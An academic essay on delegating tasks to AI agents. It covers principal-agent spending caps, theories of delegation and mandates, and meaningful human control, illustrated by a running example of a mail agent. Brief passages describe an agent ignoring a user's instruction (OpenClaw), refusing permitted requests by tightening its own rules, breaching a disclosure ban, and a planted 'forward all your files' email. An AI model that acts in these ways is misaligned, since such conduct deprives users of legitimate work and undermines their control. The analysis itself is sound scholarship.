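In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce new technology to control a task better, and then fear that it will take control away from them. He finds something similar in politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives and experts and then feel disempowered. He thinks a better understanding of delegation would help in both cases.

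Much of the paradox disappears once we specify what the user controls. Ana can reasonably be pleased that her friends get prompt answers and uneasy that she no longer chooses the words. Some of the fear may also be justified, because using a machine to gain control doesn't guarantee gaining it, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw.

Di Nucci also distinguishes delegating control from ceding or losing it. The office lights show one way to draw this distinction. The department delegates control if it installs the sensors and can still change or remove them. It cedes control if it knowingly gives the administrators all decisions about lighting and keeps no right to take them back. It loses control if it meant to keep that power but finds that the supplier has changed the software and the settings no longer respond. The lights may behave identically in all three cases until somebody tries to change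 the settings.

The absence of a person inside a machine is therefore little guide to who controls it. In *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci traces part of the public suspicion of military drones to the empty cockpit, and argues that this suspicion rests on a flawed idea of control. His argument fits what he and Santoni de Sio said about shutting drones down, since people can have a reliable way to stop a drone that has no pilot on board, which the leader in their example lacks.

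### What a limit is worth

Economists quantify some of this with a model of delegation, in which a principal must rely on someone who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) mentions voters whose officials are tempted to overspend, and trade agreements that let governments set tariffs up to a ceiling.

Suppose Ana has a human assistant who buys presents for people who have invited her to speak. The right amount to spend, *x*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros. The assistant knows *x*, but Ana knows only the range. He always wants to spend 20 euros more than is right. Measured in hundreds of euros, *x* is between 0 and 1, and his bias is *b* = 0.2. Ana's loss is the square of the difference between what he spends and *x*, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

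If Ana decides without asking him, her best choice is the middle, 0.5. Her average loss is then

∫₀¹ (0.5 − *x*)² d*x* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If she lets him choose freely, he spends *x* + 0.2, and her loss is always 0.2² = 0.040. She does better by trusting him, despite his bias, because he knows the answer and she would be deciding without it. This holds as long as his bias is below the square root of 1/12, or about 29 euros.

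Now suppose she lets him choose but caps his spending at 0.8. When *x* is below 0.6 the cap makes no difference, and these cases contribute 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When *x* is higher, he spends exactly 0.8, and the loss from these cases is

∫₀.₆¹ (0.8 − *x*)² d*x* = (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3 ≈ 0.005.

With a bias of 0.2, a cap of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss, about 0.029. For a bias *b* and a cap *c* between *b* and 1, the average loss is *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3. Its slope with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*.

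The table adds some other arrangements. The last column turns the loss back into euros by taking its square root.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ana decides alone | 0.083 | €29 |
| Ana asks for advice, then decides | 0.061 | €25 |
| The assistant decides freely | 0.040 | €20 |
| The assistant decides, up to €80 | 0.029 | €17 |
| The assistant decides, up to €60 | 0.040 | €20 |
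| The assistant decides, up to €20 | 0.173 | €42 |

The cap of 80 euros never leaves Ana worse off than free delegation. Even when the right price is 100 euros, the assistant's price is 20 euros too low instead of 20 too high. Tightening the cap to 60 euros wastes so much of what he knows that the whole benefit disappears. At 20 euros he has no real choice left, and Ana would do much better picking the price herself. A limit helps if it stops the delegate mainly where his bias does more harm than his knowledge does good, so the best cap gets lower as his bias grows.

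The right kind of limit also depends on which cases come up. In an example from Jia, put in Ana's terms, the right price is equally likely to be 40 or 90 euros, and the assistant wants to spend 10 euros too much. The best cap is 90 euros, which leaves an average loss of 0.005 because he spends 50 when he should spend 40. If Ana instead allows only 40 or 90, he picks the right price every time. When the right price is 40, he would rather spend 50, but 40 is closer to that than 90 is. Such a short menu would serve her badly if an unusual invitation arrived, as the law of requisite variety suggests.

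Often the principal doesn't know how likely each case is. Jia assumes that the principal knows only the average and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. If the bias is smaller than that average, the principal does best to draw the cap at random from a suitable range and tell the delegate which cap was drawn, which beats every fixed cap. Jia acknowledges that few real institutions set legal limits at random.

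Advice does badly in the table because the assistant has a reason to exaggerate. If Ana believed whatever price he named, he would name one 20 euros too high, so she can't rely on his figures. The most he can credibly tell her is whether *x* is below or above 0.1, and she would then spend 5 or 55 euros. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal generally prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. It also shows that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

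Doing part of the work herself can also leave a principal worse off. Kim, Rodivilov and Shin (2026), in *Gaining control by losing control*, model a project with a development stage and a production stage, where only the agent knows the conditions for production. When development takes little effort, the principal should do it herself, because the agent would shirk. When it takes a lot, she should leave it to him, because she would put too much into development and worsen the distortions in production.

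These results all measure how well things turn out for the principal. On Chin and colleagues' account, control depends on whether someone can reliably reach her goals, so the capped assistant may well improve Ana's control. But the loss would still be 0.029 if her brother had set the cap without asking her and she couldn't change it. The model therefore supports the claim that giving up decisions can bring a person closer to what she wants, but it doesn't cover whether she can take them back.

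### When the delegate is a machine

In the model, *b* stands for a difference in what two parties want. The human assistant enjoys giving expensive presents, but as far as anyone can tell, Ana's software agent doesn't. If the agent overspends, it more likely learned from more generous people or misunderstood what she meant by "small". A consistent error of 20 euros has the same effect whatever its cause, so a spending cap would work just as well on the agent.

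But a machine can err in both directions. Suppose the agent is 20 euros too high half the time and 20 euros too low the other half. Free delegation again gives a loss of 0.040. The cap of 80 euros corrects only the high errors, which reduces the loss to about 0.035. Ana would also need a minimum of 20 euros to reduce it to 0.029. Price limits don't prevent errors unrelated to price, such as sending a bottle of wine to someone who doesn't drink.

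The model also assumes that the delegate knows the right answer. If the delegate knew nothing and picked a price at random, Ana's average loss would be 1/6, or 0.167, twice what it would be if she decided alone. She can ask a human assistant how he knows what a present should cost and form some view of his answer, but an agent may give an equally fluent explanation that has little to do with how it chose the price.

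The case against vetoes may be weaker when the delegate is a machine. A human delegate who expects Ana to overrule him has a reason to shape his proposals around her likely reaction, so she loses the benefit of some of what he knows. A machine with no stake in the result has no such reason, so the only drawbacks of a veto may be the time Ana spends using it and perhaps some errors when she overrules a good choice. This wouldn't hold for a system whose training had in effect given it aims of its own.

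The company that makes the agent may also have interests that differ from the user's. A firm that earns commission from shops, for example, could build an agent that favours expensive presents. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say direct, conscious control is preferable when the routines that guide someone's behaviour may conflict with her goals, or when outsiders may take control of that behaviour and use it against her. Ana has reason to consider both possibilities, because the firm writes the routines and can change them from outside.

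Ana's spending limit would probably also be a setting in that firm's software. The calculations in the economic model all assume that the delegate can't exceed the cap, so a cap of 80 euros lowers Ana's loss from 0.040 to 0.029 only if the agent is unable to spend 90. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was also meant as a limit, but OpenClaw didn't follow it.

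## What makes control delegated rather than mere control?

The thief with Ana's password has mere control of her mail agent. He can steer it and stop it, but he has no right to do either. If he tells it to accept the gambling company's invitation, Ana has promised the company nothing.

Delegated control is mere control plus an assigned task, discretion, limits, and a user who can instruct, check and recall the system. The system's actions within its mandate must also count as done on the user's behalf.

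The thief fails the condition about assignment, because people can hand on only what is theirs to decide. Ana decides who gets an answer from her address, and the thief doesn't, however many commands he types. (He could give the agent a task of his own, such as sending out fraudulent invoices. He might then have delegated his fraud, but he still wouldn't have delegated Ana's mail.)

Delegating differs from giving a command in advance because it leaves the system some discretion. If Ana sets a rule that forwards every bank statement to her accountant, the software has nothing to decide, so she is still controlling it directly, with a delay.

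Delegation has limits even when the instruction is broad. If Ana tells the agent to handle her mail however it likes, that doesn't permit it to sell her car. Because the agent's replies count as hers, she needs a limit beyond which they no longer do.

Instructing, checking and recalling an agent serve different purposes. If Ana can instruct the agent but not check it, it may turn down the school every year without her knowing. If she can check it but not instruct it, she must either put up with its mistakes or switch it off. If she can't recall it, she has no remedy when her instructions fail. She doesn't need to use these powers often, but they have to work while there is still time to put things right.

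The last condition matters when someone else runs the agent. Ana's department might ask a secretary to set the agent's tasks, read its folders and switch it off at weekends. If the agent then accepts a talk in Lyon, Ana has to go. The law has its own tests for when one party acts for another, but in the ordinary sense, the people who receive the reply may rightly treat it as Ana's. That makes her the principal, even though the secretary gives the orders.

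### One agent in four situations

A person can have either the power to steer or the authority to assign without having the other. In the table, Ben is a colleague who has no access to the agent.

| Person | Can steer or stop the agent | Agent works under this person's mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | Yes | No | Control without delegation |
| Ana, when her settings don't respond | No | Yes | Delegation without control |
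| Ana, when they do | Yes | Yes | Delegated control |
| Ben | No | No | Neither |

In the second situation, a faulty update freezes the settings on Tuesday, and the agent goes on answering under the terms Ana set in January. She asked it to answer her mail, and her friends can still take its replies as hers. But it keeps offering people her Fridays, and she can't make it stop.

This is still delegation because she has the right to withdraw the task, even though she can't recall the agent. If she writes to the provider and to her regular correspondents that the agent no longer speaks for her, the delegation ends, even if the agent keeps sending messages.

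When the settings work, Ana can have delegated control without reading every message. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes an ideal form of delegation in which a person controls a machine indirectly, by setting its overall goals. She must have a reasonable guarantee that the machine's actions merely carry out her will, and be fully aware of how relying on it affects her own beliefs. Loi and Spielkamp think real cases rarely come close to this ideal. Delegated control, as defined here, requires less, because Ana's power to correct the agent partly makes up for the missing guarantee.

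The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. If Ana's corrections take effect only after a day, her delegated control extends to her conference plans but hardly to a lunch invitation for the same afternoon.

Ben's row also needs a qualification. Ana's agent sends reminders before the Monday meeting, and Ben now relies on them, so he no longer sets an alarm. He never asked for them and can't change them. He hasn't delegated anything in the sense used here, but he has according to the best-known theory of delegation in computer science.

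### From weak to strict delegation

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, developed a theory of delegation for software agents in the 1990s. One of their reasons, given in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), was that a leading notion of "agent" depends on the ideas of a task and of acting "on behalf of" someone, and both need explaining.

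Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) describes delegation as beginning in the mind of the delegator, *A*, who wants or needs an action that *B* can perform and includes it in her own plan. A task pairs an action with the state of the world it produces, so delegating an action always means delegating some result. Delegating a result also means delegating at least one action, though the delegator may not know which.

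In *weak delegation*, *A* exploits what *B* was going to do anyway. For example, Ben wants to remember the meeting, believes the agent will remind him in time, prefers this to an alarm, and so decides not to set one. He makes no request or agreement and has no influence on the agent.

*Strict delegation* is based on an explicit agreement. *B* knows that *A* is relying on it, accepts the task, intends to do it for her, and is committed to her. Both parties believe all this, and each believes that the other does. Falcone and Castelfranchi call *B*'s part *adoption*, in which *B* takes on a goal because *A* has it, and keeps it for as long as *A* does.

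Ana's relation to her agent fits neither description well. She does much more than Ben, since the agent answers mail only because she told it to. But strict delegation requires the agent to have beliefs, intentions and a commitment, and it is doubtful whether a mail program has them. Falcone and Castelfranchi also allow for one-sided delegation, which exists entirely in the delegator's mind, and say that in this case the delegate need not have a mind.

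Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* mentions a narrower notion of delegation, common in organisations, in which the person also empowers the delegate, gives it resources, and passes on some responsibility or duty. Ana does the first two when she gives the agent access to her account and 100 euros. The dispute about activation, below, depends on whether she can also pass on responsibility or duty.

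### From closed to open delegation

The theory's second scale measures how much the delegator leaves open. "Send this text to the dentist at nine" is *closed*, because it specifies everything. "Get me an appointment this week" is *open*, because the agent must work out how to do it. "Remind me if it seems necessary" is open in another way, because the agent must judge whether a reminder is necessary.

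The two scales vary independently. A courier may be under contract to make a delivery that is specified in every detail. Someone may also rely on a neighbour to watch the street however he likes, without ever asking him to.

People leave things open to save effort, but also because they don't always know enough to decide in advance. Ana can't specify the appointment time because she doesn't know when the dentist is free. Falcone and Castelfranchi think that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. If they're right, the condition about discretion isn't arbitrary.

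They use "control" more narrowly than most writers, to mean checking whether an action has succeeded. When *A* delegates a task, she can do the checking herself, give it to *B* or a third party, or drop it. In their account, *B* becomes more autonomous if *A* drops the checking or gives it to *B*. Ana can let another program check the agent's work and still have delegated control, as long as she can read the results and take the checking back. If the agent checks its own work and she can't verify its assessment, she no longer has delegated control.

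An open task also raises the question of how far a helpful delegate may go. Suppose Ana asks the agent to tell her editor that a chapter will be late. Falcone and Castelfranchi would distinguish five responses:

- *Literal help*: it sends the message.
- *Overhelp*: it sends the message and also proposes a new date.
- *Critical help*: it finds that the editor is on leave and gets the news to her deputy instead.
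- *Critical overhelp*: it writes to the deputy and proposes a new date.
- *Hyper-critical help*: it sends nothing, because it has noticed a penalty for lateness in the contract, and clears Ana's Thursday so that she can finish the chapter.

They say that the delegator usually welcomes this kind of initiative and has at least implicitly entitled the delegate to it. Conflict arises when the initiative disrupts another part of the plan, when the delegator disagrees about its results, or when the delegate goes beyond its role. This describes good colleagues fairly well, but Ana is delegating to a program that mistook a speaking invitation for a minor request, so she has reason to state in the mandate which kinds of help she wants.

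How open Ana should leave a task depends on how much she trusts the delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strength of three beliefs: that the delegate will have the opportunity to do the task, that it has the ability, and that it will do it. If Ana puts these at 0.95, 0.7 and 0.9, her trust is about 0.6. The calculation assumes that the three are independent, which they may not be. Keeping them separate is still useful, because a low figure for ability is a reason to give the delegate an easier task, while a low figure for opportunity is a reason to change the circumstances. People who trust a delegate too much leave too much open and check too little. They can also trust it too little and specify so much that they waste what it knows, as Ana did when she capped her assistant's spending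 at 20 euros.

### The mandate as a formal object

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe delegation mainly through what the parties believe and want. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, bases it on a record of authority. The paper is purely theoretical, so readers can judge its definitions only by applying them to cases.

The mandate, written *J*, is the record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. It sets out goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal must have created the record by her own act of authorisation, the agent's behaviour on her behalf must originate from it, and she must be able to revoke it. A thermostat's setting passes this test as a minimal mandate because it gives the device a task. A preference that only adjusts an existing service, such as the font of the agent's replies, does not pass.

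Ferreira calls an agent *delegated* if a mandate is in force and *autonomous* if none is. He therefore classes a self-driving car as delegated when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even though the car has a great deal of machine autonomy. If someone transfers a goal to an agent completely and keeps no authority over how the agent pursues it, the delegation has ended and the agent is autonomous.

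Before an agent can act on a mandate, it must translate the mandate into intentions (what to pursue), a policy (what it may do) and a profile (what matters, and how much). "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to watch for cheap trains, a spending cap and a preference for punctuality. Ferreira sees this translation as one of the first places where delegation can fail. Ana's agent presumably went wrong there, when it interpreted "minor requests" to include a talk at her old school.

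He also specifies what counts as an instruction. It must come from someone with authority over the agent, tell the agent to act, and call for action now. The system has to authenticate the source rather than infer it from the wording, so it should treat an incoming email that reads "forward all your files" only as evidence about the world, probably of a scam. A thief with Ana's password would pass the authentication but still lack the authority. Even a real instruction doesn't widen the agent's mandate. If Ana tells the agent to send her manuscript to a friend, it should refuse unless she formally amends the ban on disclosure. This would sometimes irritate her, but it would protect her from her own mistakes.

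The most original part of the account is a measure of how far a delegate falls short, which Ferreira calls *agency loss*:

*L* = *V*(*b*ᴶ) − *V*(*b*\*)

Here *b*\* is what the agent did, *b*ᴶ is the best action the mandate allowed, and *V* is the value of each by the mandate's standards. Suppose that, for the school's invitation, accepting is worth 10, asking Ana is worth 8, and declining is worth 2. The agent declined, so the loss is 10 − 2 = 8.

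Suppose the delegate had wrongly concluded that it could never accept anything, and had asked Ana instead. It would have done the best thing its own rules allowed, but the loss would still be 2, because the loss is measured against what Ana's mandate permitted. A delegate can therefore obey all its own rules and still fall short if it has made them stricter than its mandate requires.

The formula applies only to actions within the agent's authority. Suppose a co-author asks a question that only Ana's unpublished chapter can answer, and the agent is banned from sending it. If the best permitted reply is worth 9 and sending the chapter is worth 12, the formula would give sending it a loss of −3, and breaking the ban would look like an improvement. Ferreira therefore scores violations separately, and breaching a limit that the mandate marks as inviolable reduces the agent's overall score to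 zero.

He is also stricter than Falcone and Castelfranchi about doing more than the task requires. He wants agents to take some initiative, such as pointing out a calendar clash. But when two actions both do the job adequately, he requires the agent to rate the one with the smaller footprint at least as highly as the other. An action's footprint is the changes it makes, the resources it uses and the burden it leaves behind. Proposing a new date to Ana's editor might be kind, but it also commits Ana to a date.

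The weak point is *V*. A benchmark supplies the values in an evaluation, but in everyday use they have to come from the record and the principal's corrections. Ana could hardly have written down values like 10, 8 and 2 for every invitation before it arrived, and if she could, she would have little need for an agent with discretion.

Ferreira's account also supports treating authority and power as separate conditions. He distinguishes the mandate from *ownership*, which he defines as running the agent and being able to shut it down. A vendor can hold that power while a customer holds the mandate. If Ana revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for her, but it stops only if the vendor's system responds. Delegated control requires the principal to have both the right to revoke the record and a working mechanism for doing so, but the definition's phrase "can revoke" could refer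 to either.

### Can a machine accept a task?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that a person who starts a machine hasn't delegated anything in the traditional sense. He imagines a factory that builds cars without human help once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement that wasn't in the design. Calderonio argues that the robots only executed a program and didn't decide to adapt. Like all such systems, the factory does nothing until someone activates it, and it can't object to being activated.

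Calderonio is partly answering Chan and colleagues, who in 2023 explained the agency of AI systems through a relationship in which, as he quotes them, "a principal delegates tasks to an agent in order to achieve their goals". On their view, an AI system can act autonomously in pursuit of a goal it didn't choose, and the principal is responsible for what it does. Calderonio replies that delegation typically involves some acceptance by the delegate, and that responsibility for the task passes to the delegate along with the power to do it. He argues that a program can't accept a task, so a person who presses the button has activated the program rather than delegated to it. He grants that a person can assign a task to a program by a one-sided act, but he doesn't think this makes the program an agent.

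Many AI systems refuse requests, but these refusals would not satisfy Calderonio, because he thinks the machines lack a will of their own. He considers a program with a clause that lets it disregard instructions at random, and says that its refusal would express the will of the programmer who wrote the clause.

A better reply is that people can delegate without offering a choice. *Delegation as a communicative act* distinguishes delegation with an option to refuse, which resembles a request, from delegation without one, which resembles an order. Calderonio could answer that a clerk under orders can still disobey. But he also notes that responsibility doesn't pass to a delegate whom the delegator forced to perform the task. If forcing someone to perform a task still counts as delegation, delegation doesn't always transfer responsibility.

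His factory also differs from Ana's agent in that, once started, it can't stop until it finishes the car or fails. Whoever presses the button can't instruct it along the way or call it off, and so lacks delegated control even if the robots consent to the work. If the factory had a stop button, an order form and a screen showing each stage, activating it would be only the first step in controlling it.

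Being able to start something also doesn't give a person control over what follows. Calderonio holds that the relation of control persists because the machine will always need someone to activate it. But the person who activates it is like Dennett's gunner. Calderonio is mainly concerned with responsibility, and the gunner may well be responsible for where the shell lands, but he doesn't control its flight.

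The two sides disagree less about responsibility than their vocabulary suggests. Chan and colleagues hold the principal responsible for what the AI system does. Calderonio wants to hold the person who starts the system responsible. Loi and Spielkamp say that a person who delegates to a machine under ideal conditions keeps full moral responsibility for the machine's actions as well as her own. The two sides differ over whether the word "delegation" implies that some responsibility has passed to the machine.

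Most of the conditions of delegated control can be met even if machines can't consent. Ana can assign the task without the agent's consent. The agent has discretion if its design leaves choices to it, whatever its attitude to them. Her powers to instruct, check and recall the agent depend on the software and the firm that runs it. The replies count as hers because she authorised them, just as a letter from an automatic franking machine comes from the company that set up the machine.

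If a human assistant promises to keep a writer's manuscript secret, she can reproach him for breaking his word. A program makes no such promise, so its limits have to work as barriers. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was more like a request. Ferreira puts two barriers outside the part of the system that learns, one limiting what the agent may perceive and the other what it may do.

An assistant who can refuse instructions also warns his employer about bad ones. Software can give some of these warnings without consenting to anything. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, list the freedom to start or reopen negotiation among the things that determine a delegate's autonomy. Ana's agent could use that freedom to tell her that her terms don't cover a case and ask her to change them.

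### When the delegate delegates

The agent has accepted an invitation to give a talk in Lyon and hands the travel arrangements to a second agent, which uses a third to buy the train ticket. Ana has dealt only with the first agent.

Ferreira represents such chains as a graph whose nodes are people, agents and tools, and whose links each carry some authority. His basic rule is that a delegate may do only what the party before it allowed, so authority can shrink along the chain but can't grow. If Ana allows 100 euros, her agent might pass on 60 to the travel agent, which might pass on 50 to a third agent. The third agent may not spend 70, even though Ana wouldn't have minded. Her ban on disclosing unpublished work also applies along the whole chain, whether or not anyone repeats it.

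When several parties impose hard limits, the chain may do only what all of them permit. Suppose Ana insists on a refundable ticket, but the travel agent's operator allows purchases only from a supplier that doesn't sell them. The third agent then can't buy any ticket, so it has to wait or ask. For preferences, Ferreira instead requires an explicit rule for settling conflicts. If Ana would like a window seat and her department would like the cheapest fare, the rule prevents the software from silently averaging the two.

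Keeping each link within bounds isn't always enough. If Ana's agent lets three helpers spend 60 euros each, no helper exceeds the original 100, but together they can spend 180. The agent has to divide the 100 euros among them or keep a common account. Ferreira acknowledges more generally that a group of agents can depart from the mandate even if each action looks permissible by itself.

Some links pass on no mandate. A payment service that receives an amount and an account number has instructions for only one operation, and it has no more discretion than Ana's rule for bank statements.

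Authority is easier to pass on than the reasons for a task. Ana wants the early train because she hopes to have lunch with her brother in Lyon. Her agent may know this from her mail, but the second agent receives only "arrive before noon", and the third finds the cheapest ticket that meets that condition, for a train that arrives at 11:55. If each handover had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving what mattered to her, the chance of preserving it through five handovers would be only 77 per cent.

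Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry about this kind of drift in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They say current AI systems comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so in a long chain, small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next unchallenged. They want agents to recognise when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a person. Each question takes some of Ana's time, so they also suggest matching the amount of oversight to the task, with stricter controls where nobody can undo the result. Drafting an itinerary would then need less oversight than buying a non-refundable ticket.

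It can also be unclear who is at the top of a chain. Loi and Spielkamp describe an employee in human resources who rates applicants with a program that doesn't suit some of the posts. Management encourages her to use it for everything, has trained her badly, and gives her little time to do otherwise. She starts the program each time, but managers made most of the choices that led her to rely on it, so treating her as the sole principal would exaggerate her control.

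Ana's position is clearer, because the chain exists to get her to Lyon. She controls it by controlling how her agent instructs the others, as long as they follow those instructions. She may never see the full plan, and perhaps nobody does. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that when people delegate parts of a plan and leave the details open, someone knows each part, but no one has to know the whole plan. To check the work, Ana needs records of which agent did what and on whose authority.

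The power to recall authority is the hardest one for her to keep. If she cancels the trip at noon, her agent and the other agents all lose their authority, because it came from her. But an agent that never receives the message can still pay for a hotel at one o'clock. She is safer if every grant in the chain expires after an hour unless her agent renews it.

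## Must the system respond to the user's reasons?

An agent can keep to its mandate and still act in ways Ana has good reason not to want. For example, it can turn down a colleague's small request a week after he taught her classes while she was ill. Some philosophers think a system is under proper control only if it responds to people's reasons (the considerations that count for or against an action) as well as their commands. They have built this idea into a theory of *meaningful human control*, a phrase campaigners first used about weapons.

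### From weapons to a general theory

According to Wood (2026), who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called on the British government to regulate them. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics said that machines couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, that it was wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and that there might be nobody responsible if it killed the wrong people. The principle of meaningful human control, a response to these objections, says that people must remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

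The principle of meaningful human control won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. The word "meaningful" ruled out some arrangements, such as having a soldier press a button whenever a light comes on. The soldier takes part in the attack but has too little information and too few options to control it. By 2025, United Nations negotiators were instead using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older term too political.

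*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply the missing theory. It starts from guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's term for the control people have when they act from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. An autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act, so the paper adapts the two halves of guidance control into two conditions, called *tracking* and *tracing*.

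### Had the reason been different

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain has stopped a Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. A viewer sees Federer win and, taking it for this year's match, switches off the television. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that he won is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know it.

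Tracking reasons works in a similar way. If a reason *R* calls for a behaviour *B*, a system tracks *R* when both of these hold:

- If *R* were present, the system would do *B*.
- If *R* were absent, the system would not do *B*.

Suppose Ana's agent should ask her before it replies to any invitation that matters to her. She gets 40 invitations in a year, and four of them matter. An agent that declines all 40 without asking makes the right choice on 36 of them, or 90 per cent. But it doesn't track her reasons at all, because it would also have declined any of those 36 without asking if they had mattered.

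A system can also get good results by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. Ana's agent might similarly learn that she accepts invitations written in formal English, and decline one from her old school because a pupil wrote it informally.

No system tracks its user's reasons perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. Designers can make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. A car that handles cyclists badly may do well enough in a lane that excludes them, and Ana could have all mail from schools sent straight to her.

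### Someone who understands and accepts

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for what it does. Philosophers of responsibility trace blame back in time in a similar way. For example, a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed can still be blamed because he could control whether to start drinking.

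Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails this condition although nobody intends any harm. The programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Ana's agent could fail in the same way if no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. Its engineers may know that it misjudges invitations but expect users to check, while Ana accepts that she is responsible for her mail but doesn't know that the agent makes this mistake.

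Tracing also matters before anything goes wrong. An engineer who expects to be held responsible for refused invitations has a reason to fix the problem, or at least to warn Ana.

### Turning right and getting home

A person can have many reasons for a single action. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange such reasons on a scale in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, such as the intention to brake. *Distal* reasons are usually more complex and further from it, such as a plan to get home safely. Laws and social norms are more distal still, and they bring in other people's reasons.

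Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Such a car tracks its driver's proximal reasons well. If he had pressed the brake in time, it would have slowed down. But the car didn't respond to his more distal reason, which was to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it didn't detect that he was in no position to take over, even though he had ignored several warnings. A better-designed car might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

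That design would have been both more automated and under more meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree with Shneiderman that automation and control can increase together, but for a different reason. Shneiderman's phone camera lets its user make choices, whereas this car would serve its driver's purpose when he was making none.

They sketch a simple policy for such a car: it should follow the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home through fog. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, then swerves around it, because driving straight would conflict with her plan to get home safely.

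### An obedient agent and an offended department

Suppose that in September Ana tells her agent to keep replies under 50 words, decline requests unrelated to research, and remind anyone who hasn't answered within two days. The agent follows all three instructions. It declines to sign a card for a retiring secretary, reminds a co-author who is in hospital that his draft is late, and answers a student's long letter of thanks with "Noted." By December, her colleagues have stopped asking her for anything.

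The agent has tracked Ana's proximal reasons perfectly. If she had asked for longer replies, it would have written them. It hasn't tracked her wish to remain someone people like working with, which is more distal and matters more to her.

This failure is harder to prevent than the Tesla crash. Anyone can guess that a driver doesn't want to hit a lorry, but Ana never mentioned her standing in the department. The damage to it also came from the whole series of short replies rather than any single one, so an agent that checked each message for a conflict with her distal reasons might pass every one of them.

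In this theory, "the system" includes people, rules and institutions along with the machine, so the agent's software doesn't necessarily have to understand office life. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this definition to answer the objection that recognising reasons takes more intelligence than machines have. Ana could have messages from her own department wait for her approval, or read 20 sent replies on the first of each month. Either arrangement would make the larger system more responsive to her reasons, even if the software stayed the same.

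Giving priority to distal reasons can also make a system override a user's considered decision. Suppose a colleague takes credit for Ana's work and she dictates an angry message to him. An agent that follows the policy for cars might hold the message back because it conflicts with her long-standing wish to get on with people. But she may have decided that this matter is worth a quarrel. A reason isn't more important just because it is more general or further off. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their policy as only one option, and say that other policies could favour proximal reasons and give the user more freedom.

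### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to build a system from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work on, and illustrates them with a partly automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews. The last column of the table applies the properties to Ana's agent.

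| Property | What the designer must do | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays inside it | Find out from the people affected what it ought and ought not to do, and build in barriers | It can't answer condolences or complaints |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Decide what each must know, and let both update it | Ana and the agent mean the same thing by "minor request" |
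| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | Study what people can really do, and give them the time, training and means to overrule the AI | Ana can read and stop the replies she answers for |
| The AI's actions link to the decisions of people aware of their responsibility | Record those decisions so that others can follow the links in both directions | A log shows which setting led to a refusal, and who chose it |

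The first property extends the car industry's idea of an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which a car's automation is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expand the domain to cover what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure a person, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. Some barriers already exist in aircraft, where software can block a pilot's command that would take the plane outside its safe limits. Moral barriers are harder to build because people disagree about where they belong, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the edges of the domain to remain blurred.

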